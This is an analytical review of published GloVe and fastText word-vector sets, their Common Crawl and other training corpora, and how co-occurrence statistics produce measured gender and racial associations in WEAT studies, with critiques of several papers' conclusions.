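### The main published vector sets

The table combines information from the download pages of fastText and the Stanford NLP Group, which makes GloVe, with information from the papers about each set. For comparison, it includes two sets without web text. Gigaword is a collection of newswire articles, and Dolma is a large mixed corpus for training language models.

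| Set | Algorithm | Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Vocabulary (millions) | Capital letters | Known crawl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe 6B (2014) | GloVe | Wikipedia, Gigaword | 6 | 0.4 | Removed | None used |
| GloVe 42B (2014) | GloVe | Common Crawl | 42 | 1.9 | Removed | Not stated |
| GloVe 840B (2014) | GloVe | Common Crawl | 840 | 2.2 | Kept | Not stated |
| fastText English crawl vectors (2017) | CBOW | Common Crawl | 630 | 2 | Kept | May 2017 (CC-MAIN-2017-22) |
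| fastText, 157 languages (2018) | CBOW with subwords | Wikipedia, Common Crawl | English not stated | English not stated | Kept | May 2017 (CC-MAIN-2017-22) |
| GloVe Dolma (2024) | GloVe | Part of Dolma | 220 | 1.2 | Removed | Not stated; text up to 2023 |
| GloVe Wikipedia and Gigaword (2024) | GloVe | Wikipedia, Gigaword | 11.9 | 1.3 | Removed | None used |

fastText started as an extension of skip-gram, but both of its crawl sets use CBOW, the version that predicts a word from its neighbours. They also give each position around the word its own weight. fastText's *English word vectors* offers two versions of the English set, one with subword information and one without, and rounds the corpus to 600 billion tokens.

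The 2014 GloVe vectors have the biggest gap in their documentation. Nobody outside the team can tell which crawls the vectors come from, how the team selected English text, or whether it removed repeated pages. The 840 billion training tokens could come from one crawl or several, since the April 2019 crawl alone had 1.4 trillion English tokens before cleaning. Without knowing which crawls were used, a researcher can't search the original text for the passages that produced an association between words.

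fastText's sets can at least be traced to a crawl, but not to an exact list of pages. For the English set, the quality filter is missing from the description. For the 157-language set, Grave and colleagues give sizes for twelve languages, from 1.9 billion crawl tokens in Hindi to 103 billion in Russian, but not for English.

### Corpus size and rare words

A larger corpus gives rare words more occurrences. If people use a word once in every 10 billion tokens, its expected count is the size of the corpus divided by 10 billion:

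| Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Expected occurrences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe 6B | 6 | 0.6 |
| GloVe 42B | 42 | 4.2 |
| GloVe Dolma | 220 | 22 |
| fastText English | 630 | 63 |
| GloVe 840B | 840 | 84 |

If the occurrences were independent, the word would have a 55 per cent chance of never appearing in the 6-billion-token corpus. Real occurrences cluster, so the 84 in the largest corpus might come from three pages by one enthusiast, or from one passage repeated on 84 sites. Differences in case can also split them between two or three vocabulary entries. 84 occurrences don't guarantee a vector, because the word must be among the 2.2 million most frequent, and Stanford does not give the count of the least frequent word included.

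Mikolov and colleagues tested several sets of word vectors on pairs of rare words by comparing cosine similarities with human ratings. GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, and those trained on Common Crawl had a correlation of 0.52. For fastText, the correlations were 0.50 and 0.58. On analogies, which mostly use common words, switching to Common Crawl raised GloVe's accuracy only from 72 to 75 per cent and lowered fastText's from 87 to 85 per cent. The extra text seems to help mainly with words that appear rarely in a smaller corpus, although Common Crawl also differs from Wikipedia and news in subject matter.

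Grave and colleagues found the same pattern across languages. Adding the crawl raised analogy accuracy by 23.5 percentage points in Finnish and 16.0 in Hindi, which both have small Wikipedias, but slightly lowered it in German and French.

### The 2024 GloVe vectors

The newest GloVe sets might seem ideal for measuring how ten years of web text changed English vectors. Carlson and colleagues document them much better than the 2014 sets, and their description shows why a direct comparison is difficult. The Dolma set draws on four sources:

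| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 87.2 | 40 |
| Reddit | 68.9 | 32 |
| C4 | 60.0 | 27 |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 2.3 | 1 |

Almost a third of the text comes from Reddit. If *nurse* has a different association in this set than in GloVe 840B, the reason could be ten years of change on the web, the Reddit text, C4's blocklist or the books. The C4 part stops in 2019, and the other parts run up to 2023.

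The other new set is less recent than its name suggests, because about 74 per cent of its corpus is Gigaword, whose articles date from 1994 to 2010. Wikipedia had doubled in size since 2014, so Carlson and colleagues included Gigaword twice to keep the balance between the two. They chose a minimum count of 20 with the help of GloVe-V, a method for estimating the error in a word's vector. Since every Gigaword article counts twice, a word needs only ten real occurrences there to be included.

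Carlson and colleagues report that, not counting numbers and words with non-Latin letters, the Dolma set has over 500,000 words that GloVe 840B lacks, such as *chatgpt*, *situationship* and *cybertruck*. These words make up more than 40 per cent of the Dolma set's vocabulary, a surprisingly large share for ten years of change.

Capitalization may explain part of the count of new words. Carlson and colleagues subtracted the old vocabulary, GloVe 840B, from the new Dolma vocabulary, and they do not mention converting the old one to lowercase first. GloVe 840B keeps capitals, while the Dolma vocabulary has none. If GloVe 840B contains *Duolingo* but not *duolingo*, the subtraction counts the language app as a new word, although it launched in 2012. The same may be true of *Theranos* and *AAPI* (Asian American and Pacific Islander), which are listed in lowercase among the examples of new words.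 The list also includes *tarboosh*, an old word for a type of hat. The true number of new words could therefore be well below 500,000, and a count that ignores case would show how far below.

The two Wikipedia and Gigaword sets are both in lowercase, so comparing them avoids this problem, but they differ in size. The old set has 400,000 words and the new one has 1,291,146, so at least 891,146 entries had to be new even if English had not changed. Carlson and colleagues found over 700,000 new words, and the remaining entries are numbers and words in other alphabets. Some of the new words, such as *brexit* and *covid*, are new to English, but many others may have been in use in 2014 and fallen outside the old set's 400,000-word limit.

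To test the vectors themselves, Carlson and colleagues used analogies, human ratings of word similarity, and named entity recognition, in which a program marks the names of people, places and organizations in a text. The entity scores are F1 scores, which combine how many names the program finds with how many of its labels are right, on a scale up to 100. These are the results for vectors with 300 numbers per word:

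| Test | Wikipedia and Gigaword, 2014 | Wikipedia and Gigaword, 2024 | Dolma, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analogies, Google | 0.717 | 0.718 | 0.708 |
| Analogies, MSR | 0.614 | 0.594 | 0.623 |
| Similarity, WordSim353 | 0.544 | 0.486 | 0.470 |
| Similarity, SimLex999 | 0.371 | 0.338 | 0.270 |
| Similarity, MEN | 0.737 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| Entities, older news (CoNLL-03) | 90.60 | 90.72 | 90.05 |
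| Entities, modern news (CoNLL-PP) | 84.25 | 84.06 | 85.14 |
| Entities, 2023 news from 47 countries | 84.53 | 84.89 | 86.23 |
| Entities, social media (WNUT 17) | 36.64 | 37.17 | 39.44 |

Analogy scores barely changed, as expected for questions about capital cities and verb endings. Similarity scores fell on all three tests. Carlson and colleagues found that, on word pairs where the sets of vectors disagreed, the new Dolma vectors do better on near-synonyms, such as *gem* and *jewel*, but worse on looser relations, such as *plane* and *car*. The Dolma vectors also tend to place opposites close together. In the ten pairs where their scores differed most from human ratings, antonyms such as *agree* and *argue* had high similarity scores.

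The old and new vectors have nearly equal entity scores on older news. On recent news, the Dolma vectors score 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than the old ones, while the new Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors score about the same as the old ones. With only 50 numbers per word, the new vectors gain more, up to 2.5 points. In one example, a program using the 2014 vectors labelled Bolsonaro, the former Brazilian president, as a place, while one using the 2024 vectors correctly labelled him as a person.

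Carlson and colleagues attribute such gains to newer text. That is plausible for names and for words like *COVID-19*, but the Dolma corpus is also 37 times as large as the 2014 corpus it is compared with. The social media test also includes posts from Reddit, which is one of Dolma's sources. None of these tests include GloVe 840B, which would have been a closer match in size and type of text, so the scores can't show whether the 2024 web vectors are better than the 2014 web vectors.

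### Words without an entry

GloVe has no vector for a word outside its vocabulary, and programs handle missing words differently. Wolfram's *GloVe 300-Dimensional Word Vectors Trained on Common Crawl 42B* gives every missing word a vector of zeros. The cosine formula then divides by zero, and software that returns 0 instead of an error makes the word look neutral. Leaving the word out of a WEAT avoids this but changes the test. If the two target lists end up with different lengths, they no longer fit a permutation test that splits the words into equal halves.

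fastText with subword information can build a vector from the word's spelling. For a word w in the vocabulary, Mikolov and colleagues give this formula:

vector of w = v + (1/|N|) Σ x

Here v is the word's own vector, N is the set of its character sequences, |N| is the number of sequences, and each x is the vector of one sequence. A word outside the vocabulary has no v, so its embedding is only the average of its character sequences' vectors.

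A fastText model trained on text from before 2020 can still build a vector for *covid*, a word hardly anyone used then. With marks for its beginning and end, the word has seven characters and 14 sequences of three to six characters, including *cov*, *ovi* and *vid* with the end mark. These three already have vectors from training, because *cov* occurs in *cover* and *recover*, *ovi* in *movie*, and *vid* at the end of *avid* and *David*. FastText averages the vectors of the word's sequences to get the vector for *covid*. The result contains nothing about viruses, vaccines or lockdowns, because no text about the disease went into it. To save memory, fastText also makes some unrelated sequences share one vector, which adds noise.

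The method works much better when the parts of a word carry its meaning. A misspelling such as *midwiffe* shares most of its pieces with *midwife*. Carlson and colleagues list *microplastic* and *rizz* (slang for charm) among their new words. The method would give *microplastic* a sensible vector from *micro* and *plastic*, but it would not do so for *rizz*.

An unseen word's association-bias score therefore reflects its spelling. *Girlboss* would probably lean female because it contains *girl*, whatever people write about girlbosses. Less meaningful overlaps can also affect the score. For example, an invented plant name that starts with *her* shares pieces with the pronoun *her*. The 157-language set avoids this overlap because it uses only five-character sequences. With its start and end marks, *her* is five characters long, so its only piece is the whole word.

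Researchers need fastText's binary files to get vectors for unseen words. The text files contain vectors only for words in the vocabulary, so they have none for *covid*, and neither do the 2014 GloVe sets.

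## How word counts become associations

GloVe makes one pass through its corpus to build a table of co-occurrence counts, then computes its word vectors from that table alone. An association such as that between *science* and *he* must therefore come from the counts or from how GloVe turns them into vectors.

### GloVe's loss

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, counted the words up to ten places to the left and right of each word. Each time two words appeared d places apart, the pair's count rose by 1/d, so counts could be fractional. In *the programmer said she*, *programmer* and *she* are two places apart, so their count rises by ½.

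Pennington and colleagues started from the idea that ratios between counts are more informative than the counts themselves. They illustrate it with the words that occur near *ice* and *steam* in 6 billion tokens of text:

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate per million near *ice* | 190 | 66 | 3,000 | 17 |
| Rate per million near *steam* | 22 | 780 | 2,200 | 18 |
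| Ratio (before rounding) | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

*Water* is common near both *ice* and *steam*, and *fashion* is rare near both, so their ratios are close to 1. Only *solid* and *gas* help distinguish *ice* from *steam*. If *ice* and *steam* are replaced with *she* and *he*, the logarithm of this ratio is the PMI-based bias score.

GloVe looks for vectors that reproduce the logarithms of the counts. It does so by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the vectors fit:

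J = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − log X_ij)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. The terms are:

- X_ij is the pair's count, and its logarithm is the value that the vectors should reproduce.
- w_i is the vector of word i, and w̃_j is a second vector for word j, which the program uses when j is the neighbour. Their product is large if the two vectors are long and point the same way.
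- b_i and b̃_j are single numbers, one for each word in each role. They let a common word have high counts with everything without any change to its vector. Their name is "bias terms", but they have nothing to do with sampling bias or association bias.
- f(X_ij) is a weight, which makes errors on frequent pairs cost more than errors on rare ones.

The weight is (X_ij / 100)^0.75 for counts below 100, and 1 for all higher counts:

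| Count | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |

If the errors are equally large, about 32 pairs with a count of 1 matter as much as one pair with a count of 100. Pennington and colleagues chose the exponent 0.75 because it worked slightly better than 1, and offer no theoretical reason for it. In a corpus of 840 billion tokens, most pairs of common words will be far above the cap. A rare job title may have only low-weight pairs, in which case its position depends on many weak pieces of evidence.

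A pair with a count of zero has a weight of zero, so GloVe skips it. Such pairs make up between 75 and 95 per cent of the table. If *programmer* never occurs near *she*, that absence has no effect on training, and the similarity between the two words depends entirely on their other neighbours.

If the fit were perfect, subtracting the equation for *he* from the one for *she* would give, for any neighbour k:

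(w_she − w_he) · w̃_k = log (X_she,k / X_he,k) − (b_she − b_he)

The right-hand side equals the PMI-based score if the bias terms exactly capture how much more text there is around *he* than around *she*. The loss does not require this, so the vectors can encode some of the difference in frequency.

### How word2vec relates to PMI

word2vec never builds a table, but it fits something very similar. In the usual version of skip-gram, the program takes each real pair of neighbours, draws k other words at random, and adjusts the vectors until it can tell the real neighbour from the random ones. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that this amounts to fitting PMI minus a constant. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) gives the formula, in which e_i is the word's vector and o_j the neighbour's:

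e_i · o_j ≈ PMI(i, j) − log k

With five random words per real pair, the constant is ln 5, or about 1.61. It is the same for every pair, so subtracting the product for *he* from the product for *she* cancels it and leaves the PMI-based score.

The match is only approximate in practice. According to *InfiniteWalk* (2020), the original proof assumes that each vector has at least as many numbers as the vocabulary has words, although later work relaxed the assumptions. The result also applies to skip-gram, whereas fastText's crawl vectors were trained with CBOW.

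*On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes skip-gram and GloVe as factorizations, meaning that they approximate one huge table with the product of two narrow ones. The huge table contains PMI values for skip-gram and log counts for GloVe. GloVe's largest vocabulary has 2.2 million words, so the full table would have 4.8 trillion cells. The two narrow tables, which hold the word vectors, contain only 1.3 billion numbers in total.

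### How words grow similar without meeting

With so little room, training can't store every cell separately, and the best fit gives similar vectors to words with similar rows in the table. This is how words such as *oculist* and *eye-doctor* get similar vectors without occurring together, which is called second-order association. First-order association comes from two words occurring near each other.

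Suppose that *fitter*, a word for someone who assembles machinery, never occurs near *he* or *she* in some corpus. The table gives invented PMI values for three words and four possible neighbours:

| | engine | workshop | ward | patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| he | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| she | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| fitter | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine between the rows for *fitter* and *he* is 0.90, and between *fitter* and *she* it is −0.81. Real vectors reflect thousands of neighbours, most of which have little to do with gender, so the differences between their cosines are much smaller. But a page about fitters and engines that mentions no man or woman can still make *fitter* look more male, so deleting every sentence that contains both *fitter* and *he* would not prevent this.

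GloVe's published vectors combine the two kinds of association. Pennington and colleagues add each word's two vectors together, because the sum usually works slightly better. Multiplying two such sums gives four products:

(w_i + w̃_i) · (w_j + w̃_j) = w_i · w̃_j + w̃_i · w_j + w_i · w_j + w̃_i · w̃_j

Training fits the first two products to the pair's own count, so they measure first-order association. The last two compare the words in the same role and tend to be large when the words share neighbours. A user who downloads only the sums can't separate the two kinds of product.

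Caliskan and colleagues write that this compression amplifies the signal in the counts, and that raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker results in pilot work. But Valentini and colleagues found that a PMI-based score matched US job statistics about as well as trained vectors did. Both findings can be right, since PMI, unlike raw probabilities, corrects for how common each word is.

### Adding up documents

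The co-occurrence table for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents, as Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, point out:

X = X⁽¹⁾ + X⁽²⁾ + … + X⁽ⁿ⁾

Each source therefore contributes according to how much text it has in the corpus. A page of 5,000 words adds about ten times as many pairs as a page of 500. Much the same applies to skip-gram, because Pennington and colleagues show that grouping identical pairs turns skip-gram's basic loss into a sum over the same table, with each pair weighted by its count.

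Duplicating the entire corpus has little effect. Every count doubles, so every log count rises by log 2, or 0.69. Adding 0.69 to each b_i offsets this exactly, so the vectors can stay the same. Rare pairs gain some influence, because the weight of a pair with a count of 1 rises from 0.03 to 0.05 while the weight of a pair above the cap stays at 1. PMI does not change, because it depends only on proportions.

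Duplicating only some pages can raise the counts of some word pairs proportionally more than others. If a share s of a pair's original count came from pages that now appear m times, the pair's log count rises by log(1 + (m − 1)s). If those pages appear three times, the rise is 0.69 for a pair that got half its count from them and 0.02 for a pair that got 1 per cent. The bias terms can absorb a rise that affects all of a word's pairs equally, but not one that affects *programmer* and *he* more than *programmer* and *she*.

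### Mixing old and new text

The PMI-based score lets us calculate the effect of a mixture exactly. Suppose a corpus contains old and new text. In the old text, *programmer* makes up 1 in every million words near *she* and 4 in every million near *he*. In the new text, the rates are 3 and 4 per million. With natural logarithms, the word scores log(1/4) = −1.39 in the old text and log(3/4) = −0.29 in the new text. A negative score means the word leans male.

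If 80 per cent of the text is old, the rate near *she* is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the rate near *he* is still 4. The score is log(1.4/4) = −1.05. If each old page appears three times, the old text makes up 2.4 parts out of 2.6, or 92 per cent, and the rate near *she* falls to about 1.15.

| Corpus | Rate near *she* | Rate near *he* | Score | Times as likely near *he* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
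| Old text | 1 | 4 | −1.39 | 4.0 |
| New text | 3 | 4 | −0.29 | 1.3 |
| 80% old | 1.4 | 4 | −1.05 | 2.9 |
| 80% old, old pages tripled | 1.15 | 4 | −1.24 | 3.5 |

The score could therefore move from −1.24 to −1.05 between a crawl full of duplicates and a deduplicated one, even if nobody had written anything new. That change is about a sixth of the difference between old and new text.

The calculation assumes that *she* and *he* have the same mix of sources, so that 80 per cent of the text near each pronoun is old. This assumption may well be false for real corpora. If older pages mention women less often, perhaps only 60 per cent of the text near *she* is old. The rate near *she* is then 1.8, and the score is −0.80 instead of −1.05.

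A mixture can have a bias that none of its parts has. For example, a corpus might combine software sites, where *programmer* occurs at a rate of 10 per million near both *he* and *she*, with family sites, where the rate is 1 per million near both. Each kind of site scores zero. But if half of the text near *he* comes from the software sites, compared with a fifth of the text near *she*, the rates in the whole corpus are 5.5 near *he* and 2.8 near *she*, which gives a score of −0.68. The association is real in the sense that men come up more on software sites, but its size depends on how many pages of each kind the crawler fetched.

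Trained vectors won't follow these numbers exactly, because they also reflect second-order association. They still depend on the same sums.

### Ten tests on GloVe's Common Crawl vectors

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten WEATs on the 840-billion-token GloVe vectors, with word lists from earlier psychological studies. They repeated the tests on word2vec vectors from Google News. The table gives the effect sizes, along with those from people who took the Implicit Association Test:

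| Target words | Attribute words | People | GloVe, Common Crawl | word2vec, Google News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | No test | 1.50 | 1.24 |
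| The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | No test | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

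All ten GloVe results are in the same direction as the human studies, with p-values below 0.02. The effect sizes are not comparable, because the human figures measure people's response times and the GloVe figures measure how cleanly two lists of words separate. The GloVe score of 1.81 for careers and families, compared with 0.72 for people, therefore does not show that web text is more biased than people.

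In the hiring study, economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues later found that the vectors for these names are also closer to those for pleasant words. This fits the idea that unconscious associations affect hiring, but the evidence is indirect because no employer used the vectors.

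Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 of the 50 African American names in the original psychological study because those names were too rare in GloVe's web text. They also dropped 18 European American names, chosen at random. The result therefore covers only the names that web writers mention most. Rare names may also explain why four of the five tests with names gave weaker results on Google News, a corpus of about 100 billion tokens.

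Caliskan and colleagues scored each occupation word by subtracting its average similarity to male words from its average similarity to female words, then dividing by the standard deviation of all those similarities. Because the vectors represent single words, they shortened titles such as *chemical engineer* to *engineer* and left out titles they could not shorten. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of each occupation in the US. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with women's share of each name in the 1990 US census was 0.84.

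This correlation of 0.90 is the best evidence that the vectors reflect something outside the text, but it would not change if every score shifted by the same amount. If a crawl with more sports and technology pages made all 50 occupations look equally more male, the correlation would still be 0.90. It therefore shows that the vectors rank and space the occupations roughly correctly, but it can't show whether the crawl has the right balance of text about men and women.

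In an earlier draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) suggest that the text may be disproportionately American. The match with US statistics only weakly supports this, because nursing and plumbing have a similar gender balance in many other countries. In the final paper, they say only that the corpora do not represent any one population.

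### Are words for people closer to words for men?

Bailey and colleagues asked whether the concept of a person is itself closer to men. They used fastText vectors from the May 2017 crawl and three word lists:

- 30 words for people, including *person*, *humanity*, *somebody*, *folks*, *they* and *tribe*
- 38 words for women, including *she*, *woman*, *lady*, *schoolgirl* and *ms*
- 36 words for men, including *he*, *man*, *gentleman*, *schoolboy* and *mr*

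The word lists were built from existing dictionaries, and six raters who did not know the hypothesis judged how well each word fitted its concept. The average similarity of each word for people to the words for men and to the words for women was then calculated. Across the words for people, these similarities averaged 0.16 for men and 0.14 for women. The difference before rounding was 0.017, with a standard error of 0.004 and an effect size of 0.465.

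Bailey and colleagues compare this 0.465 with the 1.24 that Caliskan and colleagues found for science and arts, and conclude that some stereotypes are larger. But the two effect sizes measure different things, so they don't show which bias is stronger. The 0.465 is a difference between two average cosines, divided by how much the cosines vary, while the 1.24 is a WEAT effect size, which is a difference between two differences, divided by how much the words' gender scores vary.

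They also tested words for what people are like and what they do. Then they repeated all the tests with GloVe vectors from Common Crawl, after registering their methods in advance. The paper's supplement, *Supplementary online materials*, gives the results of these replications. A positive effect size means closer to men:

| Words compared with the gender lists | Number | fastText | GloVe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
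| Words for people | 30 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Personality traits | 538 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Traits from research on gender stereotypes | 178 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Verbs | 252 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The direction is the same in all eight tests. In their supplement, Bailey and colleagues treat GloVe as a second algorithm on the same corpus, but GloVe's vectors came out in 2014, three years before the May 2017 crawl. The text therefore changed as well as the algorithm, which makes the replication better evidence than they assumed.

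Other checks support the basic result. Bailey and colleagues removed words such as *he* and *man*, which writers sometimes use for people in general, along with their female counterparts. The effect size was then 0.43 with fastText and 0.76 with GloVe. Leaving out any single word made little difference. Giving more weight to the words that raters found most typical of the concept raised the effect slightly, to 0.49. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on less typical words like *citizenry*, *masses* and *tribe*, which probably occur often in text about male leaders.

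### The asymmetry for women

Bailey and colleagues predicted that words for women would lie closer to stereotypically female traits than to male ones, while words for men would lie equally close to both. They reasoned that if *man* can stand for any person, it should fit any trait. They tested this with 145 traits that three raters had unanimously classified as female, such as *compassionate*, or male, such as *bold*.

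The results matched the prediction. Words for women were 0.016 closer to the female traits than to the male ones (p = 0.039). Words for men were 0.003 closer to the male traits, but this difference was not significant. The second list of traits gave a similar pattern, with a p-value just below 0.05 for women. For verbs, the difference for women was larger and clearly significant.

But a symmetrical stereotype could produce the same numbers. Suppose the female traits were 0.0065 closer than the male traits to all gender words, perhaps because people use the female trait words more in writing about relationships, and each gender's words were a further 0.0095 closer to that gender's traits. The difference would then be 0.0065 + 0.0095 = 0.016 for women and 0.0095 − 0.0065 = 0.003 for men, as in the data.

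The GloVe replication with verbs suggests that such a general difference exists. Words for men were significantly closer to the *female* verbs, with an effect size of 0.35, compared with 0.66 for words for women. The supplement describes the overall pattern as consistent with the original study, but the prediction was that men's words would show no difference. A proper test would require knowing how close each set of traits and verbs is to words that have no gender.

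### What the frequency check can rule out

If the corpus contained more text about men than about women, that might explain part of the main result. To check this, Bailey and colleagues ranked their 74 gender words by how common they were in the fastText corpus, with 1 as the most common. The average rank was 35.4 for the men's words and 39.5 for the women's. The difference was not significant (p = 0.416).

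The check shows that the two lists contain similarly common words, which matters because a word's frequency can affect its cosines. But the crawl could still contain much more text about men than about women, because ranks don't measure how much more common one word is than another. *He* could rank first and *she* third whether *he* is slightly more common or ten times as common. The check also gives *laddie* as much weight as *he*. For GloVe, the supplement uses the same fastText ranks, although they come from a different corpus.

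### From one crawl to a collective concept

Bailey and colleagues interpret their result as a "collective concept", a representation that comes from the combined writing of millions of people and both reflects and reinforces common ways of thinking. The vectors do come from the combined writing in the crawl, but the cosines alone can't show whether that writing reflects how a society thinks.

Adding up word counts across documents gives more weight to people who write more. Suppose 990 people write one page each and ten people write 500 pages each. The ten supply 83 per cent of the pages, so the vectors mostly reflect how those ten use words like "person". Caliskan and colleagues say that WEAT roughly measures the average association among everyone who wrote the corpus, without showing how much writers differ. Because people who write more contribute more counts, WEAT is closer to an average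 over words than over writers.

The text describes events as well as opinions. News reports about a mostly male parliament will put *people* near *he* and *mr*, even if the reporters do not think of men as the typical human. The resulting vectors would be the same if the reporters did think that way.

Some evidence supports the broader reading. Bailey and colleagues cite experiments in which people asked to think of a person described men more often than women, and chose men more often to represent humanity. These experiments had small samples, but they measured people's thinking directly. The people-to-men association also appeared in vectors trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, so Common Crawl's page selection is unlikely to be its only cause.

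Bailey and colleagues also use the biomedical result to argue that male writers are probably not the main cause of the bias. They reason that men presumably wrote a larger share of the biomedical text than of the web text, yet the bias was about the same in both. The argument is weak because the two corpora differ in much more than their authors' sex. For example, medical writing may have fewer gendered contexts, which could hide the effect of having more male authors.

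The claim about "our species' collective view of itself" goes further than any of this evidence supports. The vectors come from English text, and Bailey and colleagues leave open whether the result depends on English, in which *he* can refer to a person of unknown sex. Removing *he* from the word lists does not remove its influence on the other vectors, because they still reflect a corpus in which *he* often appears near *person*.

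The results support the narrower conclusion that, in English web text from at least two collections, words for people appear in contexts slightly more like those of words for men than those of words for women. Bailey and colleagues propose comparing text by men and women, adults and children, and speakers from different countries to study how this pattern relates to what particular groups think. Common Crawl is poorly suited to the first two comparisons because it does not record who wrote a page.

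## Comparing corpora, algorithms and crawl years

When Bailey and colleagues repeated their test of words for people with GloVe instead of fastText, the effect size rose from 0.47 to 0.67. The algorithm may explain the rise, but the GloVe vectors also come from older web text, which a different team prepared differently. To separate these causes, a researcher has to change one at a time, by training several algorithms on one corpus or one algorithm on several corpora.

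### Several algorithms on one corpus

Lauscher and Glavaš ran the ten tests by Caliskan and colleagues on vectors trained on English Wikipedia with CBOW, fastText, GloVe and Dict2vec. Dict2vec also uses dictionary definitions to find related words, but its vocabulary lacks most of the names in the tests. An asterisk marks effect sizes that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Test | CBOW | fastText | Dict2vec | GloVe |
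| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects: pleasant, unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Instruments, weapons: pleasant, unpleasant | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| European American, African American names: pleasant, unpleasant | −0.28* | −0.09* | – | 1.16 |
| The same, names from a hiring study | −0.35* | −0.17* | – | 1.36 |
| The same, shorter lists of pleasant and unpleasant words | −0.36* | −0.18* | – | 1.40 |
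| Male, female names: career, family | 1.78 | 1.83 | – | 1.75 |
| Mathematics, arts: male, female | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.16 |
| Science, arts: male, female | 0.39* | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.28* |
| Mental, physical disease: temporary, permanent | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.35 |
| Young, old people's names: pleasant, unpleasant | 0.09* | −0.61* | – | 1.17 |

GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia associate European American names with pleasant words more strongly than they do African American names, but CBOW and fastText embeddings trained on the same text show no such association.

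The algorithms mostly have similar scores on the other tests. The large differences are in the four tests that compare names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and in CBOW's low score for science and arts. Using names doesn't seem to cause the differences by itself, since all three algorithms that could run the career and family test score between 1.75 and 1.83. But that test uses very common names, such as *John* and *Lisa*, and names like *Jamel* are much rarer.

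Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText may pick up less bias because it relies partly on spelling. That can't be the main reason, because CBOW ignores spelling and scores even lower on the three tests with African American names.

The asterisk on GloVe's 1.28 for science and arts is probably a misprint. With eight words in each target list, an effect size of 1.28 should have a p-value below 0.01, and the same result appears without an asterisk in the paper's comparison of corpora.

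### One algorithm on several corpora

For that comparison, Lauscher and Glavaš used GloVe vectors from three corpora:

| Test | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers, insects | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| European American, African American names | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| The same, names from a hiring study | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| The same, shorter lists | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
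| Male, female names | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics, arts | 1.2 | 1.1 | −0.2* |
| Science, arts | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6* |
| Mental, physical disease | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.7* |
| Young, old people's names | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.8* |

Embeddings trained on Common Crawl score higher than those trained on Wikipedia on seven tests, the same on two and lower on one. The average difference is only 0.11, whereas switching from GloVe to fastText on Wikipedia changes the scores by 0.71 on average. The four tests that compare names with pleasant words account for 86 per cent of that change.

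How much the corpus matters depends on which two corpora one compares, so the algorithm does not always matter far more. The scores for tweets differ from those for Wikipedia by 0.49 on average, and the association between mathematics and men disappears in the tweets.

Lauscher and Glavaš do not give corpus sizes. If they downloaded Stanford's pretrained GloVe vectors, the "Wikipedia" corpus also includes newswire, and the Common Crawl corpus is at least seven times as large, so the two differ in size as well as type of text. The low bias scores for tweets could reflect what people write on Twitter, a smaller corpus, or the shortness of tweets, which leaves few neighbouring words to count. Lauscher and Glavaš expected tweets to show more bias than an encyclopedia and call the result surprising.

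They also expect bias to grow with corpus size, because more text contains more contexts where bias can appear. This is doubtful, because adding more text of the same kind leaves the proportion of biased contexts unchanged. It should make a bias score more precise but not larger.

Their comparison of fastText vectors from seven Wikipedias doesn't fit the expectation well either. The German Wikipedia is the second largest of the seven, yet its average effect size is 0.92, close to the 0.88 and 0.81 of the two smallest, Turkish and Croatian. Lauscher and Glavaš infer that German texts are less biased, but a more cautious reading is that the translated tests are noisy. In Turkish, science leans strongly male compared with the arts (1.72), but mathematics leans female (−0.88), which is hard to explain as a stereotype.

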